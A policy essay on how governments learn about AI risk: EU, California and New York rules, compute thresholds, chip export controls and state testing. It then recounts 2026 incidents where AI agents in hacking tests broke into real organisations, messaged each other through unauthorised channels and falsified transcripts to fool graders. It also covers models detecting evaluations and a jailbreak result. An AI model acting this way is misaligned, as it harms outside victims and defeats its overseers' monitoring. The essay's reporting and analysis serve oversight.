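Several governments have recently given themselves a right to information about artificial intelligence, although they have no right to inspect each other's biological laboratories. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties since August 2025 on companies that develop general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

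These laws differ in how much an official must know to apply them. If a law requires a company to publish a safety plan, the official can check the company's website for it. If the law requires the company to reduce the risk of a catastrophe to an acceptable level, the official has to judge the risk, as the funding agency had to do with the influenza experiment.

### Publishing a safety plan

California's law relies mostly on disclosure. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a page in a public database of AI laws, requires developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they look for catastrophic risks, what they do about them and how they use outside testers. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1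 billion of damage by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. Developers must also summarise their test results when they release a model, and every three months they normally send the state a summary of any risks they have assessed from using their models internally.

SB 53 does not specify how safe a model has to be, but it requires a company to follow its own framework. An official may therefore have to compare what the company did with what it promised, which takes less expertise than judging the model but much more access than reading a website. The requirement also rewards vagueness, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to take appropriate measures than a promise to hold back any model that helps novices to culture anthrax.

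Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* defends the approach as a way to build the evidence that later regulation will need. The International Center for Law & Economics admires the same method in commercial spaceflight, but outsiders can see when a rocket crashes. How much California learns about AI will depend on what companies have to report. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies can therefore keep most near misses to themselves, and California may end up with the same gap in its records that made laboratory accidents hard to estimate.

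New York's legislature passed a more demanding bill in June 2025. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says that the version signed that December required tests for unreasonable risk without defining how much risk was unreasonable. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she complained of broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of the law with text close to California's. Earlier proposals in California had also been stricter than its final law, and would have required a "kill switch" for some AI and audits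 by outsiders, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

A critic of state control could argue that the legislators gave up because they did not know enough to define an unreasonable risk, but company lobbying may also have been a reason. Courts have applied standards of reasonable care to new machines for well over a century without a numerical limit on risk, although usually after an accident, when people can see what went wrong.

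New York kept some differences, including a requirement that a company report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new state office can write further rules, which may require companies to give more information after an incident. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

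### Ordering a company to reduce a risk

The EU requires more of companies and therefore of its officials. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for weaknesses and misuse, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists harms the Commission wants these developers to address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines. Before ordering a correction, its staff must decide that the company's precautions are inadequate.

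A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, makes this easier by turning part of the judgement into procedure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment under which companies assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. An official can check much of this from an organisation chart. But the commitment also requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture", and, as with the technician's training certificates, a chart that lists a risk officer doesn't show whether anyone listens to them.

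The economist Bronwyn Howell argues that such rules mistakenly assume developers already have a clear idea of the dangers, when even insiders are still finding out what their models can do. In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors* (2024), she counted 767 uses of "risk" in the EU text and found uncertainty mentioned only in the legal sense. She is right that ordering a company to assess a risk does not tell anyone how large it is. But a company ordered to test a model may discover something it did not know, and incident reports exist because some dangers will surprise everybody.

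Legislators can also fail to foresee which technology they will need to regulate. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, never used the words "large language model", according to the Brookings analysis of innovation and regulation mentioned earlier. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the EU sped up negotiations to cover such models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Brookings also describes a regulator that fixed on a technology too soon. By 1962 the American Atomic Energy Commission accepted only applications for "proven reactor concepts", which helped light-water reactors dominate the industry, although engineers at the time did not consider them the most promising design for safety or efficiency. The EU has reduced this danger by leaving much of the detail to guidelines and the code, which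 are easier to change than the Act.

| Duty | Where it applies | What an official must know to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | California, New York | Whether the plan exists and covers the required topics |
| Follow the published plan | California, New York | What the company did internally |
| Report serious incidents | EU, California, New York | Whether the company has left any out |
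| Document the model and summarise its training data | EU | Whether the documents are complete and accurate |
| Test the model and reduce its risks | EU | What the model can do, and whether the precautions are enough |

### Counting operations

All these laws use a compute threshold to decide which models deserve the most attention. Legal duties apply when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the Commission's guidelines as reproduced by PPC Land (2025). California and New York both use 10^26. That figure appeared earlier in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Biden's order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

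Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate the total. A model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The standard estimate is therefore:

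training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 10^11 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's line. Another 1.7 trillion tokens would take it to the line. To reach California's line, the developer would need about eleven times as many tokens as it started with. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only those.)

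Companies do most of the counting themselves. They must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the threshold or they expect it to, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* says they must include their estimate and explain their method. Meeting the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a company may contest the presumption and that the Commission can designate other models as having systemic risk. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* lists criteria for designation, including the number of parameters and the size of the data set.

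### Why the count is a poor guide to danger

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance falls to roughly a third each year. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, twice California's threshold. If the trend holds, a developer could produce the same ability with 10^26 operations after about eight months. After three years it would take 7.4 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold as well.

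Ordinary abilities that once took more computation than the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations can now be reached with less. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a better model, V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

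A fixed threshold can also become too low. As companies build larger computers, models that cross 10^25 operations become ordinary, and officials receive notifications about products that are no longer considered advanced. Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. The EU's underlying test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, which suggests raising the threshold as those models improve. If the aim is to catch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should come down each year. SB 53 is meant to track the frontier, but according to its opening findings, models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future.

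Computation after the main training run further weakens the link between training computation and capability. California and New York count later training by the developer, including reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, but they do not count the computation used when people run the model. A model with 10^11 parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce a token. A short answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 2 × 10^14 operations, while repeated attempts at a hard problem might use ten million tokens, or 2 × 10^18 operations. This ten-thousandfold increase may turn a failure into a success, yet the total is only one five-millionth of the EU's threshold.

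People can also change a finished model cheaply. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that someone who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, which the guidelines judge by whether it used more than a third of the original training computation. If the modifier cannot find out that figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for less than $200, using far less computation than either threshold. Officials who relied on these thresholds would not learn of such a change.

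The three laws also differ on distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The EU's guidelines add the large model's computation to the small one's total. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, but the amended law's definition does not mention them.

Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would not show how people use the model. Currie and colleagues give the example of a customer-service chatbot that someone starts using for mental-health advice. The risk changes although the model and its computation stay the same.

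### The case for a crude measure

Defenders of thresholds can accept all of this, because the count only has to select which models officials should examine, and it is available before any better measure. No one can test a model before it exists, but a company has to reserve chips for a large training run months ahead. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission as saying that training takes "considerable planning", so companies can predict whether they will cross the threshold.

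Officials can check the number of operations without understanding the model, much as a nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium without understanding a country's physics. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second when it works at 40% of its maximum speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would take 29 days to reach 10^25 operations. An electricity bill showing that they had run for three months would cast doubt on a company's claim to have stayed under that threshold. The inspector would still need the right to see the bill, and would have to establish that the company had not used the chips for something else during that time.

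False alarms also cost little when they lead only to an examination. Suppose 50 models cross the threshold and one of them is dangerous. Examining them all at $2 million each would cost $100 million. If this prevented half of the expected harm from the dangerous model, it would be worthwhile when that harm exceeded $200 million. If the state instead banned all 50, and each harmless model was worth $1 billion to society, the ban would be worthwhile only if the expected harm exceeded $49 billion. It is therefore reasonable to use such a crude measure to trigger a duty to disclose, but not to trigger a ban.

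The defence is weaker when the count misses a dangerous model. A company can train one with 9 × 10^24 operations and owe the public much less information. The EU can designate such a model if somebody notices it, but California and New York have no such power. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. Those criteria favour another count of something physical, even if a better indicator of danger exists.

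### Chips designed to fit the rule

The United States has already had to correct a technical measure of this kind. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip generally needed a licence only if it computed quickly and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Officials reasoned that training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so they restricted the chips best suited to that work.

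Nvidia's leading chip, the A100, exceeded both limits. Within weeks the company announced the A800 for Chinese customers, which computed just as fast but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second with other chips. It later made the H800, a similar version of its next chip. Both were legal, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the department dropped its limit on how fast chips could exchange data. Its new main measure multiplied the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each number it works with, and the main limit was 4,800. An A100 or A800 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is over that limit. The department also limited performance per unit of chip area, so that companies could not avoid the rule by selling many small chips in place of a large one.

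Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under one of the lower limits, 2,400. It had less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed, but its memory was faster, which matters a lot for running a finished model. As developers began to get better results by letting models work on a problem for longer, the H20 became more useful than its score suggested. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China.

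Since then the government has mostly loosened the controls. It agreed to license the H20 again in July 2025, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share. A January 2026 rule let officials consider such sales case by case for chips with up to 21,000 on the same computing score and memory speeds of up to 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800. Large sales did not follow immediately. *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (HotHardware, 2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast in August 2026 still assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China.

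The first rule failed because officials chose the wrong measure, and Nvidia's engineers knew better than they did how to build a good chip that stayed within the rule. Officials could read about the A800 in November 2022 but took another eleven months to change the rule. They were also slow to respond to the H20, although its specifications were known. A lack of knowledge had little to do with the later permissions. Officials knew in 2025 that the H200 was more powerful than the chips they had banned, and the President decided that the sales were worth it.

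The chip export controls had some effect even while they used the wrong measure. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. But Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the controls' limits, and AI developers could respond to computation thresholds in the same way. A developer that can estimate its computation in advance can aim for 9 × 10^24 operations, just below a threshold of 10^25.

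### Governments that test models themselves

An agency can learn much more about an AI model than about an altered influenza virus, because it can run the model on a simulated computer network and watch what it does. The test has to be well isolated, since models broke out of several such tests in 2026.

The British government's AI Security Institute has done some of the most detailed work of this kind. It began in 2023 as a task force with £100 million, and it hires researchers who could work for AI developers. In spring 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated multi-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert days. The model was the first to complete the whole attack, although it failed on most attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

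The institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in more than a quarter of runs, the model tampered with software that other organisations would install, though nobody had asked it to and these targets were off limits. An earlier OpenAI model had done this in about one run in sixteen. Officials could not have worked out these figures from the amount of computation or from a safety plan.

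Such tests are better at showing what a model can do than what it cannot, because a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been given poor instructions or too little time. The institute also depends on the companies' cooperation, because British law does not require them to hand over an unreleased model.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. It is part of the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, and its staff has numbered in the dozens at most. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. DeepSeek had made no such agreement, but it had published the models' parameters, so the center could run them on its own computers. The center found that when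 testers used a common technique to get around safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

New York is trying to build its own expertise. Its new office had its first full-time employee in September 2026, though staff elsewhere in the state's financial regulator were already working on the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the law (Finance.ua, 2026), about what Congress allowed the federal center. In November Governor Hochul also opened a research center at Binghamton University, where 80 researchers will test AI systems, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the center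 has $55 million in backing and will help the office review companies' safety plans. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, which may be a weakness. It could test a publicly available model but not one that a company keeps for its own staff.

The EU's AI Office has more than 125 employees, including lawyers and economists as well as technical specialists, and many of them work on promoting AI or on other parts of the Act. In 2025 it sought contractors, for about €9 million, to help assess dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 experts. But the EU has to compete for technical staff with the companies it supervises. Howell adds that these officials will need to understand the industries that use AI as well as the technology, and people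 learn that mostly by working in them.

### The Commission's first questions

In late August 2026 the Commission used its new powers for the first time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked leading developers, which she did not name, about security, safety and copyright (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

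Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One asked about safety, security, independent testing and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. (Accounts differ on the date. Mondaq gives 29 August, which was a Saturday, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), gives 24 August.)

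Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, although Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, a company can ignore a simple request without penalty. But the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models that fails to answer or gives false information. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can then evaluate the model itself.

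The Commission needed very little knowledge to send the copyright questions, because anyone can see that a summary is missing. The safety questions were harder to write, and the answers will be much harder to judge. A company can describe its monitoring accurately and at length without revealing that it misses most attacks. Arab48 (2026) noted that the Commission was still reviewing replies in October and that receiving a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

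### Whether this answers the critics

The British tests are good evidence that a government can learn in time what a finished model can do, contrary to critics of state control, who say it cannot acquire the knowledge it needs in time. The institute needed a copy of the model, skilled staff and a few weeks. It did not have to foresee the course of AI research or gather scattered facts from thousands of people. Whether a model can attack a network is also a fairly scientific question, of the kind Hayek thought experts might answer well.

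The critics' argument is stronger for models that do not exist yet. A test can come too late if a model is dangerous while its developer is still training it or using it internally. California and New York try to address this by requiring summaries of risks from internal use, but the companies write the summaries. To decide whether a training run should begin, a government would have to predict its result from the planned computation, which is about as poor a guide as the ferret experiment's budget would be to its findings.

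Governments have also done very little to find out what their rules prevent. Publishing a safety plan takes a large company some staff time, so officials can require one without knowing much about the benefits they are displacing. But the EU can also order changes to a model. To use that power well, the AI Office would have to know what customers would lose and whether a less burdensome precaution would work as well. Companies that build products on the model have much of that information, and none of the duties described here requires them to report it.

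Governments still lack some knowledge because they lack money or legal powers, which legislators could provide without solving Hayek's problem of dispersed knowledge. Britain has experienced testers but cannot compel companies to admit them. The EU has that legal power but still has to hire many of the people needed to use it. The American center lacks both a large staff and a general right to demand access.

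## Whether AI developers know what governments do not

A legal right to question AI developers is of little use if the developers do not know the answers. Many critics of state control assume they do, and the case for leaving safety to developers rests largely on that assumption.

Suppose a company has tested whether its new model can help a novice grow anthrax, and keeps the result to itself. This is information asymmetry, because the developer knows something the regulator does not, and a law that makes the company publish its results would remove the asymmetry. Now suppose nobody has run the test, or nobody knows how to run a good one. This is shared ignorance, and the regulator will learn nothing about the danger even if the company answers every question honestly.

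AI companies also keep so many records of what their models do that a company can hold the evidence of an accident for months before anyone there reads it. Until then, its staff know no more about the accident than the regulator does, although they could find out much more easily. This happened several times in 2026, when models being trained or tested broke into other organisations' computers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

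Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it announced that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI did not know that its own AI agents had carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills.

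On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had left behind, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that its agents were the likely attackers, and said so publicly on 21 July. Each company held part of the evidence, which is the kind of dispersed knowledge Hayek described, but both companies were private, and they had to exchange messages to combine what they knew.

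Some people at OpenAI had known parts of the story much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of shared software. They repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later. The leaders handling the July problem did not know about the message board seen in May.

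Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Some of them look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. In May, the company may have struggled to tell one odd agent from thousands of other oddities. Its handling of the 27 June alert is harder to excuse, because staff had investigated the alert and linked it to the right test. If a government laboratory had done the same, critics would cite it as proof that bureaucracies cannot use what they know.

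### The Medicare breach

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar cases and found one in Australia. An internal model researching a question about medical spending had broken into a Medicare statistics site run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the national health insurance scheme. The model retrieved non-public files, but OpenAI has found no sign that it saw any patient's records.

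Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the event. (It was still 18 June in California when the breach happened, and counting from that date gives 84.)

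Nobody knew about the breach for up to 54 of those days, and for at least the last 29 only OpenAI did. A duty to disclose could have shortened the 29 days. Under a 72-hour limit like New York's, the email would have arrived by 15 August. But no reporting deadline could have shortened the period before that, because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed. A duty to disclose also depends on how the law defines an incident. Under California's law, a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury, and this one hurt nobody.

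The Australian government had not noticed the breach of its own website either. At a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

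Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". A short delay for that reason is sensible, since early reports of an accident are often wrong. But after a month OpenAI still did not have the facts right. Its email said that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. On 28 September the company published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI now said the model had retrieved credentials. At the hearing Kwon accepted that it was better to inform people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

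By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. In at least one other case, journalists informed the public first. OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, after a news agency revealed that the agents had taken over a German wiki (Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026)).

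### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic began to search its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that both Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises, had believed the test machines were cut off from the internet. Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the victims on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. It managed to reach two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. (Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.)

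The evidence had been in the companies' files for about three months without Anthropic knowing about it. Once somebody had a reason to look, finding it took a day.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* mentions that Google's Gemini also broke into several systems. It does not say when the break-ins happened or when Google discovered them, so we cannot tell from the article how long Google knew.

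| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the victim found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, on its own |
| Medicare statistics site | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from OpenAI's email of the day before |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | 24 July | From 27 July, when Anthropic told the two it could reach |

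Each announcement also helped to uncover further incidents. Hugging Face's evidence helped OpenAI identify the attackers, OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its files, and OpenAI's wider review found the breach in Australia. When a company discloses an accident, other companies learn what to look for, and some will find incidents that nobody knew about. The rule that disclosure corrects unequal knowledge but not shared ignorance is therefore slightly too pessimistic.

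### What the outside investigators learned

OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

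Outsiders can evidently learn a great deal in six days if a company gives them access. But OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The scope also excluded OpenAI's own handling of the incident, which a regulator would particularly want to know about. METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future and that this influenced some drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the law to require investigations after serious incidents, with the kind of access that US government air-crash investigators have.

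Even with full legal access to developers' records, a government would need a great deal of computing power to make sense of them. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was also using its models to help search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. At that rate, 20 days of searching would cost $10 million, the most that Congress allowed the American government's testing center in 2024.

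The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. Investigators would learn what the company already knows from complete transcripts and interviews with staff. They would also need experiments in which researchers remove part of a model's training data and see whether its behaviour changes, because OpenAI can only partly explain why its agents behaved as they did. The company did not discover that cheating had increased during the training of one model involved until it went back through the records after the attack. One of the investigators, who studies such behaviour professionally, wrote an essay on the case titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

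### A release that OpenAI called off

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October 2026 release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A regulator who depended on published documents would have had no reason to object to the model. The case is a strong example for critics of state control, because OpenAI knew something important that the public did not and acted on it at some disadvantage to itself.

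This is only one example, and nobody outside the companies knows how often they have seen worrying results and released a model anyway. In June, OpenAI's staff had seen a sign of trouble and let the test continue. By late September, the company also had other reasons for caution, because the Australian breach had become public a few days earlier and American politicians were already investigating the attack on Hugging Face. It is hard to tell how much of the change was due to what OpenAI had learned and how much to what it now stood to lose.

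A government might also have been able to learn this, since Britain's AI Security Institute had found a similar fault in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, by testing it before release.

### Why measurement is hard for everyone

METR's "time horizon" is a common measure of an AI model's ability. METR records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance reaches 50%. METR can find this point only if the model fails enough of the tasks.

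METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure the best models. In spring 2026 it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a test included five tasks longer than that and a model completed three, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anything from 15% to 95%. METR can write longer tasks, but timing them means paying skilled people for days or weeks of work, and better models may arrive before that work is finished. A developer can pay for more of this work than a government can, but it cannot make people complete each task faster.

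Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Anthropic's three incidents came from 6 of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If all runs carried the same risk, a tester who tried 1,000 would have a 96% chance of seeing no incident, and would need about 70,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But four of the six runs came from a single exercise whose fictional company had the same name as a real website, so a tester with different exercises might have run millions without a similar accident.

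Some models also recognise tests and behave differently in them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, as it seems to have done in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that seemed to represent being tested, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Only someone with access to a model's internals can do this experiment, which gives developers a real advantage, but it does not tell them how much of the good behaviour in any other test is genuine.

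In Anthropic's incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and took real systems for part of a test. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its next action would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it had reached a real company and carried on, while a newer research model stopped when it realised the same thing. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but the cases do suggest that a model's behaviour depends partly on whether it believes the situation is real, and testers cannot fully control that belief.

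Test records may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI says the attempts it saw did not affect the logs its graders and monitors use.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective measures, and one that waits for stronger evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which has more than 100 expert contributors and the support of more than 30 countries.

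This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but Collingridge assumed that people who wait will learn more. With AI, evidence can go out of date as fast as researchers collect it. A careful study of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory might take a year, and by then the developer may have replaced the model twice.

The International Center for Law & Economics would deal with the dilemma by relying on existing law while officials collect evidence. The 2026 incidents give this view some support. Companies learned from accidents that are not known to have killed anyone, and changed their tests and security within weeks. If the government had written detailed testing rules in 2025, it would probably have shared the companies' mistaken belief that the test machines were isolated, and the rules might have made that belief harder to correct.

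Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence makes governments neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more evidence to delay regulation. On their view, a government that waits for evidence is in effect deciding to let developers keep building and releasing models. AI companies also produce much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Casper and his colleagues therefore want the first regulations to make companies produce and share evidence about risks.

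The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that policy should be based on evidence and that governments should generate that evidence by requiring more transparency from companies and protecting outside researchers. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments should also restrict AI before the evidence is available.

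In the earlier calculation, waiting was worthwhile only if the agency would learn something from it. That result supports Casper and his colleagues on the narrower question of disclosure, since in the Medicare case the Australian government learned nothing by waiting until OpenAI decided to write to it. It gives much less support to an early ban, which would also stop some of the tests from which everyone learned.

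### What is left of the premise

Critics can no longer assume that AI developers know what their models are doing. They can still claim that developers are better placed to find out, since they have the records, the computers and access to the models. That is a good reason to have companies do most of the searching, but not to let them decide whether to search. Anthropic could have searched its records in May, but did so only after a competitor's accident became news. It became news because Hugging Face noticed the attack, which Services Australia and two of Anthropic's victims failed to do. A defender of markets might say the market worked because the news frightened every AI company into checking, but that pressure depended on Hugging Face noticing.

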